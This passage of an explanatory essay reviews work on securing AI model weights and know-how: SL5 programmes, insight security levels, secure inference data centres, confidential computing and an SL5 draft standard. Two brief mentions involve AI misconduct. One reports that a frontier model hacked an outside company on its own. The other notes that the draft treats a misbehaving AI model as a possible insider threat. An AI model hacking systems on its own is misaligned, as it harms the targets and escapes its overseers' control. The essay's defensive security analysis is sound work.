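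Public evidence is unlikely to settle the question soon. Many of the national security experts told the team that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Nevo and his co-authors conclude that a study based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate what states can do. They give this as one reason their own assessments may be too low, and add that attackers probably have methods that security experts don't know about.

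If so much stays hidden, that is also a reason to consult people with inside knowledge, though the reasoning is somewhat circular because the evidence for the secrecy comes from the same people. But the claim that much stays hidden is plausible, and some public cases support it. In the SolarWinds operation, which Nevo attributes to a group sponsored by Russian foreign intelligence, the attackers had undetected access to government agencies and companies for about 14 months. Such cases are good evidence that states can stay hidden for a long time, but they help much less in deciding whether a particular attack deserves a 3 or a 5 at OC5. For those scores, readers mostly have to trust the experts and the team's summary of what they said.

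## What Nevo, his co-authors and his centre did after 2024

"Securing AI Model Weights" described SL5, its highest level of protection, as a goal that might take about five years to reach. Much of the later work is about how to reach it. Nevo proposed a national programme, his centre published a design for a data centre, and Lahav's company studied how to protect models while they run. A separate study extended the 2024 framework from weights to the know-how behind them.

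### The case for preparing SL5 early

In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published Nevo's essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The essay starts from a market failure. AI companies have good reason to protect their property, but they bear only part of the harm if they fail to. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

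As evidence, Nevo cites two safety policies in force when he wrote. Google DeepMind planned SL2 protection, which would stop opportunistic professionals but not criminal gangs or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both policies covered models that had already become dangerous, so the companies weren't simply postponing stronger security until that point. However, a company may protect its models better than its published policy promises.

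In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) similarly argue that the U.S. government should take responsibility for the security of frontier AI companies instead of leaving it to the companies' commercial judgement.

Nevo wants the government to develop the tools for SL5 over two to three years, but he doesn't ask it to impose SL5. The aim is for the country to be able to adopt the tools quickly if AI models become important enough to national security. Companies might then use them voluntarily, in return for incentives, or because the law required it. He argues that having this option does not in itself slow AI progress. That is true of the research, but using the tools would slow ordinary work a good deal, and companies are likely to resist that.

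The programme covers hardware, software, staff, facilities and shared operations such as quarterly attack exercises, in which US intelligence agencies would try to break into important AI systems. The work on facilities has three stages:

1. The Defense and Energy departments and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would study feasibility, including legal powers and whether existing sites could be converted.
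2. The government would build small pilot centres that run models but don't pretrain them. These would test the technology, train staff and give emergency shelter to models that turn out to be critical after training.
3. Government and industry would build full-scale centres for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them through partnerships like those at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

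This sequence lets the government stop early if the results are poor. But the emergency shelter may come too late if developers discover how dangerous a model is only after training it. By then, its weights have been on ordinary systems for some time, and a capable state may have copied them.

### Protecting know-how as well as weights

Bradley worked with Mitch and colleagues on their 2025 governance study. Nevo and Bradley returned to the 2024 framework in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published on 20 July 2026. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems work better, such as a new architecture, a training method or a cheaper way to run a finished model.

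Such insights are valuable because they save computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate, based on language models from 2012 to 2023, that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Over a year, that is a gain of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

or roughly threefold. Someone who stole a full year's worth of improvements could therefore match a model's performance with about a third of the computing power.

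A thief who steals a model's weights can use the model at once, but learns only some of the techniques behind it. Stealing the techniques instead means having to train a model first, which takes computing power, data and skilled engineers, but the thief can reuse the techniques in every later model. A well-funded rival laboratory could gain a great deal from a stolen training method, while a small criminal group might get little from it except the chance to sell it.

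Know-how is also much harder to contain than weights. A company can keep weights on a few servers and limit how fast data leaves them, but such limits do little to protect a few lines of code. A researcher can also leave with an idea in their head. Workshop participants thought even an insight as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

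The study's main answer is compartmentalisation, dividing the know-how so that few people hold all of it. The study's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the 2024 levels.

| Level | How the company divides its know-how | Examples of other additions |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No special division | Intrusion detection, monitoring of key devices |
| ISL2 | Only teams that need sensitive research see it | Exit procedures for departing staff |
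| ISL3 | Formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements | No personal devices for AI research, monitoring for insider threats |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Shielded rooms, strict travel rules, planted false information to trace leaks |
| ISL5 | Nobody works across the most sensitive compartments | No remote work on insights, living quarters on site, separate supply chains |

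These measures are in addition to suitable protection for the weights, partly because weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them. The two levels can differ. A company that thinks spies are mainly after its weights might choose SL4 for the weights and ISL2 for its know-how.

The study lists 44 attack vectors and describes 38 as carried over from 2024 and six as new. The new ones include drawing information out of staff in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning secrets from former employees. However, only about 30 entries from the 2024 list, which Nevo's 2025 essay reprints, reappear in the study under similar names. Password cracking and intentional backdoors, for example, no longer have their own entries, while seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants now do. The authors may have merged and split entries, so comparing the lists requires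 checking the individual names.

The experts agreed that people were the main weakness but disagreed about expensive physical protection, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was worth the money, while most from intelligence considered it essential against states. Each group may be right about the attackers it knows best.

The more serious objection to the upper levels is that strict compartments prevent AI researchers from combining ideas from several areas, which they often need to do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede this and describe ISL4 and ISL5 as a fundamentally different way of operating. They reply that their framework describes what protection against a given attacker would probably require, without recommending that anyone adopt those levels.

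### A more formal method, with fewer experts

The 2026 study drew on 20 experts, compared with the 32 interviewed for the 2024 weight-security report. The team sent out worksheets asking for ratings of attacks and defences two weeks before a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten of the experts attended the workshop and ten contributed remotely. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, using a standard protocol, whereas the first interviews for the 2024 report had been informal.

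The researchers then coded the workshop notes and interview transcripts, labelling passages by topic, such as the type of attack, the class of attacker or the reason for a judgement. One label marked passages where an expert's own background might explain why they thought an issue important. Coding makes the analysis more systematic than the 2024 team's judgement about the "center of mass" of opinion. It did not cover experts who only filled in worksheets, so the reasons come from a smaller group than the ratings.

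The published breakdown is less helpful than the one from 2024 because it sorts participants by expertise rather than employer, so readers can't tell how many worked for AI companies. It also lists only one specialist in AI research, which seems too few for a study of AI techniques, though security staff at AI companies may know the subject well.

The scores are also harder to interpret. According to the methods chapter, experts gave yes-or-no answers on whether each attack was feasible, and the team combined these and converted them to a five-point scale. But a later chapter describes ratings from 1 to 5. If the first description is right, a high score may reflect agreement more than likelihood. If every expert thought an attack had a 55% chance of success, all of them might answer yes, which could produce a 5. The same opinions would have produced a 3 under the 2024 definitions. Scores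 from the two studies can't be reliably compared without knowing how the conversion worked.

### A data centre for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, proposes special buildings for running trained models (inference) at SL5. The proposal closely resembles Nevo's pilot stage. RAND credits the work to CAST. Nevo's part is unclear, but when RAND asked him in July to name an important recent study, he chose the centre's recommendations on highly secure data centres.

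The design divides the system into separate parts and strictly controls what passes between them. Some links are data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would mathematically verify the protocols that connect security zones and leave out unnecessary features. These measures are meant to protect the weights, the algorithms and the data that users send to the model.

About four months earlier, Comer and Young (2026) presented a design in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* that gives a better idea of what this would be like to operate. It describes an AI data centre with no networking, fixed software, few people on site and tight limits on what enters the building. Users would have to accept delays and intermittent service. Comer works at RAND and the two designs share several constraints, so the designs may well belong to the same project.

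Comer and Young also criticise a common way of designing secure systems: taking a general-purpose system, listing the threats and adding controls. They think this has "limited upside" and prefer to start with the losses an organisation must prevent, then remove every unnecessary step and feature. They don't mention the 2024 levels, which rely heavily on lists of attacks and controls. The two methods can be combined, since designers still need a list of attacks to test the finished system against.

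The August report claims that such centres "can be implemented today using proven technologies". In 2024, Nevo and his co-authors said that SL5 was not yet possible for a model that interacts with the internet. The two statements are compatible because the new design does without most of what made the problem hard, including open connections and frequent software changes. It is also for inference only, so it wouldn't protect a model during training.

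However, using proven parts doesn't prove that the whole building will work. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, and suggests using the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general service. RAND is best read as claiming that construction needn't wait for a scientific breakthrough.

### Irregular's work with Anthropic

Lahav's company, Irregular, has worked on a less restrictive way to protect a running model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which it wrote with Anthropic under its old name, Pattern Labs, develops confidential computing, one of the measures on which the experts had agreed most strongly in 2024.

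The difficulty is that a computer has to decrypt a model's weights in order to use them. Confidential computing does this inside a sealed area of the hardware that even the machine's operating system can't read. The process has three main steps:

1. The hardware measures the software in the sealed area and signs a statement of what is running there.
2. A separate service checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the software is the approved version.
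3. The model runs inside the sealed area, and the answer leaves in encrypted form.

A company could then run its model on a cloud provider's machines without giving the provider access to the weights. The same method can hide users' questions and the model's answers from both the provider and the model's owner.

The paper doesn't cover training or the links between AI chips. An insecure backup of the weights would defeat the arrangement, according to the paper. The sealed area also has to include the AI chips, which are separate from a computer's main processor, and not all AI chips have the necessary features.

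Irregular says the paper goes beyond the "brief directions" in the weight-security report. It names Lahav as chief executive and as co-author of that report, but it credits the paper to the two companies, so his contribution is unknown. The paper also confirms that Lahav's company was working with a frontier AI developer a year after the RAND report, but not whether it had such clients during the 2024 interviews.

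### Cheaper attacks

Nevo thinks better defences are becoming more urgent because AI will make skilled attacks cheaper. In his July 2026 interview with RAND, he called cyberattacks the most imminent risk and pointed out that a frontier model had hacked an outside company on its own that same week. Once criminals everywhere have such models, he expects the shortage of skilled people to stop limiting cybercrime.

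In a 2025 essay, Nevo argues that attackers will have the advantage in the near term. They can try a new AI tool immediately on existing weaknesses, while defenders usually have to test it, get approval and install it across important systems without breaking them. This is a good argument about timing, but it doesn't show how long the advantage will last. Defenders who own the software can also use the same tools to find flaws before anyone attacks.

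The attacker classes in "Securing AI Model Weights" compare an operation to one with a given staff, time and budget, so they still make sense when AI does some of the work. But if Nevo is right, a lone amateur with a good enough model might carry out an operation that once took ten professionals. A company that chose SL2 because it expected only minor criminals could then need SL3, even though its enemies hadn't changed.

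### From security levels to standards

The most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into requirements comes from outside RAND. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026.

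The draft takes its definition of SL5 from the weight-security report but changes the framework in several ways. It supplements NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already use. It covers sabotage and loss of service as well as theft. It also treats a misbehaving AI model as a possible insider threat, although this version has no measures specifically for that threat. It covers training and research, which RAND's inference centres don't.

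The weights would sit in "weight enclaves", isolated areas within a network that has no outside connections. Only approved, signed software could run there, and a physical limit on outgoing data would stop anyone copying the weights quickly. Larger transfers between enclaves would require encrypted disks or similar media. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, a problem that Thiergart and colleagues leave unresolved.

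They also doubt that today's AI chips are good enough. Protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends partly on the main processor, and manufacturers' security claims generally exclude physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop. These are some reasons to be cautious about RAND's claim that proven technology is sufficient, though a small centre with fixed software and very few visitors has less need for perfect chips.

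Staff vetting is another unsolved problem. Thiergart argued in a May 2025 talk (*Security*, 2025) that US security clearances were too slow for AI companies, that many key technical staff were not US citizens, and that the extreme compartmentalisation common in secret government work would reduce productivity too much. Her group's draft instead proposes five tiers of private vetting. It describes these as the strongest feasible approximation of government clearance but leaves open whether they would be enough without government help.

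The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a company could adopt all of them and still fall short of SL5. MATS, a research training programme, reports that Thiergart's team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies. Those trials should reveal more than another document would about whether people can work under such rules.

RAND has also been working on a lower security level, SL3. Jair Aguirre of RAND gave a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard" at a workshop on AI data centres on 22 July 2026, according to NIST's programme (2026). Thiergart spoke about SL5 in the same session. SL3 is a sensible place to start because it is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, whom every frontier company has to worry about, and doesn't require the isolation of SL5.

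Neither project is an official US standard. The workshop was part of NIST's own effort to develop standards for secure AI data centres. Five days after the SL3 talk, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft for comment that starts from established practice for supercomputers.

### Do AI companies use the levels?

RAND's statement that Nevo's work "set a standard for security now used in many frontier AI labs" is partly right. There is public evidence of a connection at three companies:

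- Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, as Nevo described it, set SL2 as the protection for certain dangerous models.
- Anthropic co-published the paper on confidential inference, which uses SL4 and SL5 as its reference points. Several of its staff also contributed to the SL5 Task Force's draft.
- OpenAI's 2025 policy had no concrete security benchmark, according to Nevo, but its head of security, Dane Stuckey, contributed to the same draft.

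So people at leading companies know the levels and use them to discuss security. "Many" is harder to support from these examples, and contributing to a draft doesn't mean adopting it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse the document.

The word "standard" also overstates what the two frameworks are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, including Nevo, write that the benchmarks in both are not a complete standard or compliance regime. A company can therefore say it aims for SL3 without accepting a fixed set of tests. Aguirre's title suggests that RAND may want to change this for SL3.

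A company's use of the vocabulary is little evidence of how well it is protected. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own impression and that nobody had stated it publicly. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a project description by the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosted the project, says more firmly that current best practice doesn't reach SL5. Thiergart and the institute both want more investment in security, which gives them some reason to emphasise the gap, but they also had unusually close contact with the companies' security staff.

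Even a company that adopted every SL5 measure couldn't prove that it was safe from the most capable states. Under the 2024 definitions, SL1 to SL4 require a system that "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, while SL5 requires only one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. An audit could confirm that the measures were in place, and a realistic attack exercise of the kind Nevo proposes could expose weaknesses, but neither could show what a billion-dollar secret operation would achieve.
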